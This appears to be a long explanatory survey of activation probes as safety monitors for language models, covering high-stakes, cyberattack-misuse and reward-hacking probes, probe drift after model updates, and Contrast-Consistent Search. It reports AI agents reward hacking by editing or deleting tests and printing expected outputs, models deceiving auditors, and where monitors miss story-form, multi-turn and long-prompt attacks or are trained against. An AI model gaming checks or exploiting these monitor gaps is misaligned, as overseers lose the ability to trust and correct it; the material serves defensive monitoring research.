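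*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, argues for difference in means. In the example, danger changes only the first activation, but logistic regression also gives weight to the second to compensate for language. The paper finds that the two methods classify about equally well, but that the difference-in-means direction has more effect on the model's output. For an alarm, accuracy matters more than the direction, which is important to someone who wants to know what the model itself represents.

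### Combining the tokens

The builder also has to choose a layer and a way to combine the tokens' scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by repeatedly fitting a probe to part of the labelled data and testing it on the rest. It then compared six ways of combining the scores. The table applies them to an invented five-token text with scores of −1, −1, 4, −1 and −1.

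| Method | How it combines the scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all tokens | 0 |
| Last token | Score of the final token | −1 |
| Maximum | Highest score | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over neighbouring tokens (two here, 40 in the study) | 1.5 |
| Softmax | Average with weights proportional to exp(score / 5) | 1.0 |
| Attention | Average with weights that the probe learns | Depends on the weights |

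The attention probe has two learned directions, one that scores each token and one that sets its weight. It performed best in development, slightly ahead of the softmax and mean probes, while the last-token probe consistently did badly. In one example, "jammer" got a high score, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

### What a successful probe shows

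In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted probes at many points in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict what each picture showed. The error fell almost steadily, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Later layers hold information about the picture in a form that a linear classifier can use, though they cannot contain more of it than earlier layers. A probe that fails at one layer therefore doesn't show that the information is missing there.

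A probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio put probes in a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. Passing the images through its random weights reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They fitted probes to ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They also made a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising which word has which tag. They call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks *selectivity*.

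| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large probe could do nearly as well on tags that have nothing to do with grammar. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. These accuracies are for sentences the probes had not seen in training, but memorising still helped because the same words appeared again. A monitor that has only memorised vocabulary can therefore pass a test on new conversations from the same source.

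Some researchers dispute that control tasks are a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they don't resemble natural language, because a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, always gets the same tag in a control task. Belinkov (2021) adds in *Probing Classifiers* that it is unclear how to build such a task for a property of a whole sentence. Whether a conversation is dangerous is the same kind of property. Builders of monitors can still compare the probe with a classifier that is given only the words.

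Belinkov's main criticism is that a probe may detect information that the model never uses. In one experiment he describes, researchers removed a grammatical property from a model's activations by fitting one linear probe after another and deleting the directions they found. Even where the probes had been accurate, the model didn't necessarily become much worse at predicting words. In another experiment, however, adjusting activations in the way a probe indicated made a model better at sentences that test subject-verb agreement.

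A probe that flags something about the conversation itself can work even if it relies on information the model never uses. That reliance is a bigger problem when someone treats the probe's score as evidence of what the model knows or intends.

### High-stakes conversations

GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training texts for the probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. It first generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, about the same topic and kinds of people. In one situation, for example, a teacher discovers a chemical plant discharging waste into the sea, and in the other, a teacher's pupils are losing interest in making compost. GPT-4o then turned each situation into a short text with a given tone, length and language. It rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded texts with middling ratings or low confidence.

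Using pairs makes it harder for the probe to rely on topic or tone, but individual words were still strong clues to the label. A classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, using words such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "whiskers" for low. The researchers removed the texts that were easiest to classify from such words.

The finished probe still responded to some of them. It flagged a question from someone who had gone out through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Ethical-sounding language could also cause errors, as in a prompt that argued for "responsible money laundering". A request for instructions on harassing people could score lower if it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

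The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on new texts made in the same way as the training data. The researchers then tested it on six outside datasets, which included medical reports, social media posts and prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and its average AUROC was 0.916. A word-based classifier did much worse on these datasets, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary. Asking Llama-3.3-70B itself to judge each conversation gave an average of 0.929 but took more than a million times as much computation. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor detected 55%.

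GPT-4o also labelled the outside datasets, so these figures measure how well the probe agrees with GPT-4o. To check the labels, the researchers rated 20 texts from each dataset, with two people rating each text. They agreed with GPT-4o on whether the stakes were high or low 87% of the time, and with each other 78% of the time. On the prompts written to provoke harmful answers, many of which depend on cultural knowledge, they agreed with GPT-4o 75% of the time and with each other 58% of the time. "High-stakes" has no settled meaning, and the probe learns GPT-4o's interpretation of it.

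The tests were also easier than live traffic would be, because the researchers had again discarded ambiguous texts. However, the probe improved with only a few labels from the setting where it would be used. Adding 32 labelled examples from the outside datasets to its training raised its score, and with more examples it scored higher than the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

The researchers also used the probe to decide which conversations a more expensive monitor should check. The best candidates are those the probe is most likely to misclassify, but identifying them directly requires ground truth, which the researchers did not expect to have in deployment. They instead chose the conversations with probe scores closest to the median, which an operator can estimate from recent traffic. Combining the two monitors usually worked better than using the probe alone. But half the test conversations were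 high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two classes. If only one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary conversations. The researchers do not recommend the rule for real deployments.

Belinkov points out that someone has to decide in advance which property to probe for. A stakes probe, for example, would be a poor substitute for a deception probe. Among several datasets on which Llama-3.3-70B sometimes deceives, higher stakes, as rated by GPT-4o, went with more deception on some and showed no clear relationship on others. On a dataset in which the model can hide a possible rule violation from an auditor, higher stakes went with less deception.

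### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a good score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for detecting it. Goodfire computed a difference-in-means direction from activations on simple synthetic code examples and found that this direction also appears when AI agents reward hack in much longer runs. The agents were three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, working on three common benchmarks.

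Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activate the direction most strongly to find out what it represents. One is about designing processors to do well on speed tests without being fast in ordinary use. Another is about a machine learning system that cheated at turning aerial images into maps by hiding information in the maps. Both are prose, which is evidence that the direction represents something more general than a pattern in the synthetic code. But the strongest examples don't show what produces a middling score, and a monitor has the most trouble with cases near its threshold.

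Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs, and reports that the probes catch hacks that language models reading the chain of thought miss. Both results depend on the criteria for calling a run a hack. Goodfire's description of reward hacking includes copying solutions from memory, reasoning about hidden tests and recognising that the task is an evaluation. Copying a solution is clearly cheating when the model was told to work the problem out, but a model that recognises an evaluation may still do the work honestly. Counting recognition alone as a hack would therefore raise the reported rate.

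If a language model's reading of the transcript serves as ground truth, any hack that only the probe catches counts as a false alarm. Showing that the probe catches hacks the language model misses therefore requires other evidence of what happened in the run. False alarms are also harder to measure when most runs are hacks. If 96% of runs are hacks, a monitor that flags every run is right 96% of the time, and 1,000 runs include only 40 honest ones to measure false alarms on.

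Labels can also come from a program. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), each training environment has a verifier that labels every response as a hack or not. The researchers trained probes on labelled responses from the original model and from versions that had learned to hack. This method doesn't need another model to label the responses, but it does need a rule that can detect the hack. The verifier also supplies the labels for evaluation, so a kind of hack that it overlooks would not be labelled as a hack in either the training or the test data. The researchers also chose each probe's layer by its AUROC on the test data and reported results on the same data, which makes the probes look somewhat better than they are.

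Even with reliable labels, a probe can learn the wrong thing. Jiang, Li and colleagues (*HACKTRACE*, 2026) had Qwen3-8B write programs and revise them after seeing test results. In one setting, the model could also edit the tests. GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files showed an attempt to cheat. Jiang and colleagues then trained monitors on two labels. One covered every attempt, and the other covered only successful attempts, in which the program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set.

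The table gives the AUROC of four activation-based monitors when the model could edit the tests, comparing runs on the same problem.

| | Detecting attempts | Detecting successes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on attempts | 0.962–0.998 | 0.721–0.819 |
| Trained on successes | 0.133–0.650 | 0.882–0.987 |

An AUROC of 0.133 means the monitor usually scored a cheating attempt lower than an honest run. In the training data for this setting, only 294 of 11,003 attempts succeeded, so the second label marked more than 97% of them as harmless. A company that collected its examples from incidents where cheating worked could make the same mistake, and a test using the same labels would not reveal it.

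Jiang and colleagues checked their labels more thoroughly than most. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of an earlier set of about 107,000 runs. A person who reviewed 305 runs with help from a language model agreed with the final labels on 97.0%. They present the human review as a check on the labels, not a measurement of the labels' error rate.

They also tested whether activations were necessary. A classifier using 22 simple features of the final code and tests reached an AUROC of 0.985 across both settings. Their best probe on activations from writing the code reached 0.987. It averaged the eight highest token scores, a method adapted from Google's Gemini probes. Combining the file features with three activation monitors gave 0.997. GPT-5.4's input included some of the same file features when it made the labels, which may have helped the file-based classifier.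 Unlike the final files, activations are available while the model is still writing. Three quarters of the way through the last round, the probe's AUROC was already 0.949.

Most of the examples of cheating came from a model that was instructed to pass the tests by any means necessary. When it could not edit the tests, it was also told that printing the expected outputs would count as success. Without these instructions, it cheated in only about 1% of runs. Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured how well their monitor works on deployed agents.

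## Probes after the traffic or the model changes

A probe keeps producing scores even when they have become less reliable indicators of the property it was trained to detect, and without labels nobody can tell that more of them are wrong. Few alarms could mean that there are few attacks or that the probe has stopped detecting them.

A probe can become less reliable when the developer changes the model, because the same conversation may then produce different activations. It can also become less reliable when users bring conversations in which the property looks different from the training examples, even if the model stays the same. After a model change, an operator can run stored conversations through both versions and use the difference in activations to repair the probe, often without labels. This comparison doesn't help with new kinds of conversation, so someone has to find out which of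 them have the property.

The size of a change is a poor guide to how much it will harm a model's performance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of a model that uses tabular data. Losing a whole group of columns might hardly affect the model, while a short delay in updating another column might make it much worse.

### Detecting requests for help with cyberattacks

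*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes fitted to Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. These prompts look a lot like requests for help defending a system, which are common and useful, and somewhat like ordinary coding questions. The researchers left some kinds of prompt out of the training data to test how the probes would handle them.

| Kind of prompt | Fitting | Setting the threshold | Testing |
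|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long harmless prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks altered with known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
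| Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appeared in more than one column. The ordinary user traffic for fitting came from one Google product, and the traffic for the other two columns came from another. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks and the harmless security questions.

The researchers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a security question. They chose these weights because real attacks are very rare and they wanted almost no alarms on ordinary use.

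### A short attack in a long prompt

The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made each one by combining a short request with whole code repositories, putting the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Fitting a probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as fitting it on short ones, partly because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. The researchers therefore wanted a probe they could fit on short prompts that would still work on long ones.

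A made-up example shows why the usual ways of combining token scores fail. Suppose every harmful token scores 4, every harmless token scores −1, and a score above 0 raises an alarm. The attention probe gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of a harmless one.

| Method | 10 tokens, 5 of them harmful | 1,000,000 tokens, 5 of them harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 4.0 | −1.0 |
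| Maximum | 4 | 4 |

Under attention, the five harmful tokens in the long prompt have a combined weight of 740, and the harmless ones have 999,995. The harmless tokens in a long enough prompt will outweigh the harmful ones, however much weight the probe gives each harmful token.

The *MultiMax* probe replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

f = sum over heads h of max over tokens j of (v_h · y_j)

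Here y_j is the activations at token j after a small neural network transforms them, and v_h is a direction the probe learns for head h. Each head takes its highest token score, and the probe adds these scores up. If one head's highest score is 4 and the other's is 3, the total is 7, no matter how much harmless text surrounds those tokens.

Using the maximum token score has the opposite weakness, because false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 scores high by chance. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has about a 1% chance of containing such a token, but one of 1,000,000 tokens almost certainly contains one. The researchers compromised by taking an attention-weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and using the highest average. With a plain average, one stray token scoring 4 among nine scoring −1 gives −0.5, while five harmful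 tokens scoring 4 among five scoring −1 give 1.5.

| | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 38.5% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
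| Attention probe, also fitted on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The mean probe missed only 14% of short attacks, so an operator who tested it only on short prompts would not have seen that it missed nearly all the long ones. The rolling-window probe, which the researchers selected for further work, performed almost as well as the attention probe fitted on long prompts, but could be fitted without them. The researchers also ran AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions. After about 2,500 designs, it too had arrived at probes that take maxima.

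### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

The researchers also combined a probe with a language model in a *cascade*, which has two thresholds. Prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold count as harmless, and those it scores above the upper one count as attacks. The language model classifies the prompts in between. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. One cascade did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These differences are uncertain, because most of the error bars overlap and the researchers compared the possible thresholds on the test data.

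A cascade also can't correct a probe that is confidently wrong. In the example above, the mean probe gives the long attack almost the lowest possible score, so the prompt would never reach the language model.

### The attacks that probes still missed

A better way of combining tokens also helped catch known jailbreaks. The mean probe missed 70% of them, while the rolling-window probe missed 2.4%. The improvement was much smaller for attacks rewritten as stories and for attacks spread over several turns, even though the training data included some multi-turn attacks. Flash also missed a sizeable share of both types.

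Another probe, trained with attention weights and then switched to maxima, missed only 2.7% of the multi-turn attacks and 3.9% of the stories. But it flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts and 70% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The researchers say their methods don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

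The probes failed on long prompts partly because of how they combined token scores, so a new formula could fix that. A request disguised as a story may produce different activations from a plain one, and if the individual token scores don't contain the signal, no formula for combining them can recover it. The researchers conclude that probes need varied training data as well as a good architecture.

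### Which kinds of conversation the training data must cover

How much worse a probe performs on a kind of conversation missing from its training data depends on the property it detects. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) fitted probes for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, between 10 and 590 for each probe. Each request specified which class to write, and that class served as the label. Checkervarty tested the probes on 14 sets of other conversations, each of a different kind. For instruction-following, the kinds included needless refusals and replies that contradicted a supplied document.

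With Gemma-3-27B as the monitored model, cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 lowered the AUROC of the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes by a few hundredths, and that of the instruction probes by up to 0.21. Checkervarty then compared how many conversations each probe needed to reach half of its total improvement.

| | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
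| Kinds of conversation | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Conversations needed, only the kind being tested | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Times as many needed, all kinds mixed | About 1 | About 2 | About 5 |
| Improvement kept without the kind being tested | 95% | 90% | About 67% |
| The same, with real conversations | 95% | 76% | 51% |

Each kind of conversation is about equally easy to learn. A high-stakes probe trained on one kind can also recognise high stakes in others, but an instruction probe trained on needless refusals has little ability to detect contradicted documents. If a new kind of conversation appears in the traffic, the instruction probe's performance will therefore drop much more than the high-stakes probe's.

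A builder can estimate this before deployment. The builder writes down the K kinds of conversation that the property covers, generates examples of each, fits a probe to one kind at a time and measures its average AUROC on the others, T. Checkervarty's rule is that mixed data requires

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many conversations as data of the right kind. For instruction-following, K = 6 and T = 0.80, so R = 3. The measured figure was about 5. The rule came within a factor of two on 12 of the 14 test sets with real conversations and on 8 of 13 with generated ones.

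The list of kinds of conversation has to come from someone who knows or can guess what the traffic will contain. When the language models were given only the definition of the property, instruction probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 with 590 conversations. The average rose to 0.84 when the models were also given a description of each kind in the test data. An operator who notices a new kind of conversation and can describe it can therefore get labelled examples with little effort, but these only partly substitute for real ones. Probes fitted to generated examples of exactly the right kind levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96, while probes fitted to real examples reached 0.99 to 1.00.

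Adding more labels doesn't eliminate error. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes fitted with a million labels still had an error of 0.111 on the 7-billion-parameter base version of OLMo-3, an open model, and 0.072 on the 32-billion-parameter version.

When the language changes, a probe's ranking can remain useful even though its scores no longer mean the same thing. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem. Probes fitted on English could still rank many problems in other languages, but the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages. To learn what a score of 0.8 means in a new language, someone has to check whether the model's answers in that language are right.

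### The same model with different rounding

The smallest changes to a model's computations are unintentional. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are, and they may store numbers with fewer digits than the probe's builder did. Both affect rounding. Batch size does so because it can change the order in which a processor adds numbers, which slightly changes the total. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, fitted 768 probes to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri tested batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats: float32, the most precise, and the shorter float16 and bfloat16.

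When the probe read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of its verdicts changed between set-ups. When it read the 20th token of the model's answer, 2.8% changed. Almost all of these changes came from answers in which the two runs had produced different words. Where the recorded tokens differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where they matched. Rounding can tip the choice between two nearly equally likely next words, and the rest of the answer can then differ too. With bfloat16, changing only the batch size gave 25% of the answers a different 20th token. A verdict that changes because the text changed need not be a mistake.

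Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy figures because they offset each other. If 15 verdicts in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 13 go from wrong to right, 28 have changed but accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. At the 20th token, accuracy moved by 0.31 points on average, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed. AUROC moved by at most 0.05 points on a 100-point scale. With float32, changing the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

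An operator who needs repeatable verdicts on generated text can use software that gives the same result at any batch size, or run the finished text through the model again under fixed settings. Neither method requires labels. In float16, Gemma-3-4B's activations grew too large for the format and most of the stored values became NaN ("not a number"), which made the failure obvious. Khatri's tasks were easier than most safety monitoring, where more cases lie close to the threshold and rounding would probably change more verdicts.

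### Updating the model

Developers also change models on purpose. They *quantize* a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, or *fine-tune* it, training it further on new examples. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes for four properties to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied the probes unchanged after up to 12 such updates. This gave 2,520 comparisons, counting different layers and repeated fits.

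Quantization lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. After fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, AUROC fell that much in 43% of cases, and in 54% when Duan fine-tuned a model that was already quantized. AUROC ended below 0.70 in about one in seven fine-tuned cases. Across all updates, probes for personal information had large drops most often, in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that predict whether the model will refuse a request. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that the personal information probes read.

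Duan refitted probes to the updated activations and recovered 98% of the lost AUROC in the median case, so the information was usually still there. In an invented example with two activations, a probe with weights (2, −1) gives a conversation with activations (2, 1) a score of 3. An update then rotates all the activations by a quarter turn, so the same conversation has activations (−1, 2). The old probe now scores it −4, although the activations still separate dangerous conversations from harmless ones as well as before.

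*Realignment* undoes such a change without labels:

1. The operator runs the same prompts through the old model and the updated one.
2. A fitting program finds the map A that best turns each prompt's new activations back into its old ones.
3. For live traffic, the operator applies A to the new activations and passes the result to the old probe.

In the example, A turns (−1, 2) back into (2, 1), and the score is 3 again. Finding A doesn't require knowing which prompts were dangerous, because each prompt's new activations are matched with its old ones.

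Duan tested realignment on 216 cases. In 105 the probe didn't need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard, but many recovered much more. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought them back to about 0.86, the same as before the update. The repair failed when Duan matched new activations with old ones from different prompts.

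Realignment requires access to both versions of the model. An operator who has kept the original labelled prompts can instead refit the probe to the updated model's activations, as long as the labels are still correct. They will be if they describe the prompt, such as whether a user is asking for help with an attack. If they describe the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task, the operator would need to label the new behaviour, because the updated model may behave differently on the same prompt.

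Some updates barely change a probe's direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared directions for detecting whether a model recognises that it is being tested across successive versions of the open model Olmo. On a scale where 1 means identical, the directions from versions with further training scored at least 0.998 against each other, but only 0.72 to 0.83 against the base model's direction. Updates that train the model to lower the probe's own score are more troublesome. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that an unchanged probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues, and tests updating the probe throughout training.

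### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

Duan's criteria for a failed probe use AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. An update that adds 2 to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but may push many harmless prompts over the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect for probes that detect harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version.

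In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1% when the base version of Mistral-7B was replaced with the version trained to follow instructions, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. In a first group of nine comparisons, mostly between a base model and its instruction-trained version, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight. In a second group, mainly updates to models already trained to follow instructions, it at least doubled in two comparisons and at least halved in one. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

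The comparison in which the alarm rate fell is more worrying. Between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, recall dropped from 74% to 37%, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator would have seen fewer alarms and might well have taken that as a good sign.

An operator can correct the false positive rate with about 1,000 stored harmless prompts, which must resemble current harmless traffic. The operator runs them through the updated model and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them reach. In all nine comparisons of the first group, this brought the average rate to within 2% of its target. The new threshold may not restore recall, however. After the large Mistral-7B change, recall was 35% at the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update. An operator can measure recall by running stored attacks through the new model, because their labels are still correct.

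Realignment was less reliable for this purpose. Shire and Kim tried it in 27 cases, nine of them with models they had fine-tuned themselves. The false positive rate remained off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one type of map, and in 13 with a map restricted to rotations and reflections. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore also check its threshold.

### Moving a probe to another model

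A probe for one model usually doesn't work on another, which may not even have the same number of activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoided this problem by describing each conversation by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, or *anchors*. They ran the same 300 to 600 anchors through both models. For each new conversation, they joined the activations from all layers into one list and measured the angle between that list and each anchor's list. They used only these angles as the probe's input.

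In the rotation example, suppose the old model gives two anchors the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conversation at (2, 1) makes angles of 27° and 63° with them. The quarter turn moves the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the conversation to (−1, 2), but the angles stay the same. If two models arrange conversations in similar ways, a probe fitted to the angles in one should therefore work in the other.

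Bakker and Louizos fitted probes on some models and applied them to a new model without using its labels. They used labels from the other models to choose which probe to transfer. The table compares the transferred probes' AUROC with that of an anchor-based probe fitted to the new model's labels.

| What the probe predicts | Fitted to the new model | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, science questions with four choices | 0.986 | 0.980 |
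| Correct answer, questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a mathematics solution will turn out correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length. The anchor-based probes lost more performance at a practical threshold than AUROC suggests, especially on unsafe replies and the questions about misconceptions. They also held up better than ordinary probes when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned the models.

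Changing the model and the traffic together gave mixed results. A probe fitted to competition mathematics on one model reached 0.705 on school word problems with another model, compared with 0.630 for an ordinary probe when only the problems changed. Probes for unsafe replies reached an AUROC of 0.796 when moved from Toxic-chat, a collection of real conversations, to the curated BeaverTails prompts, but only 0.651 in the other direction. The real conversations lay further from the BeaverTails anchors. An operator could measure that distance without labels, and a large distance would suggest that the anchors cover the new traffic poorly.

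Similar anchors don't guarantee that a probe will work, though. When Bakker and Louizos applied their mathematics probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the AUROC was 0.524, close to chance. Probes fitted to labelled solutions from GPT-OSS-20B reached about 0.785, so its activations did contain the information. The transferred probes still produced a score for every solution, and Bakker and Louizos needed the labels to find out that those scores were nearly useless.

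## Probes and scores built on the model's own consistency

Collecting labels is the expensive part of fitting a probe, so some researchers instead require the model to be consistent. One group of methods searches inside the model for a quantity that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. Another samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning. Neither needs a person to judge which answers are right, but consistent answers can still be false.

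### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which fits a probe using only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. CCS writes out each of a set of yes-no questions with both answers, producing a *contrast pair* such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then records the model's activations at the last token of each text.

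The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. In this invented example, the first activation responds to the last word and the second to truth:

| Text | True? | Activations | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | True | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
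| Are cats mammals? No | False | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are snakes mammals? Yes | False | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are snakes mammals? No | True | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The "Yes" texts average (5, 0) and the "No" texts (−5, 0), so only the activation that responds to truth is left.

CCS then fits a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for the pair is

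loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which forces the probe to commit itself. For the question about cats, four possible pairs of outputs would give these losses:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
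| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe's probability for "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.85, and outputs of 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.15. These answers are opposite but have the same loss. CCS therefore finds an axis that separates true statements from false ones, but its loss doesn't determine which end is true.

Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose the end that gave the higher accuracy on the test set. They also describe how the logic of conjunctions could, in principle, identify the ends without labels. In practice, a few questions with known answers would be enough. If a probe separates true from false correctly on 71% of questions, one question with a known answer identifies the right end 71% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 does so about 93% of the time.

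Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets with equal numbers of each answer. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted to labels. Rewording the prompt changed the accuracy of CCS about half as much as it changed the accuracy of the models' own answers.

Burns and colleagues hoped that such a probe could eventually detect a model that says one thing while its activations represent another. As a first test, they began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weak evidence about lying, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual prompt may have confused UnifiedQA without misleading it. They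 did not test models that deceive on purpose.

### What else satisfies the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS loss does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. The loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0² = 0 in the first case and [0 − (1 − 1)]² + 0² = 0 in the second. The probe is therefore perfectly consistent and confident, even though its output depends only on that property.

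Their second theorem covers probes with outputs between 0 and 1. Reversing such a probe's answers on any set of questions leaves a slightly corrected version of the loss unchanged. The theorems don't show that training will find these probes, or that a linear probe can represent all of them. That depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice.

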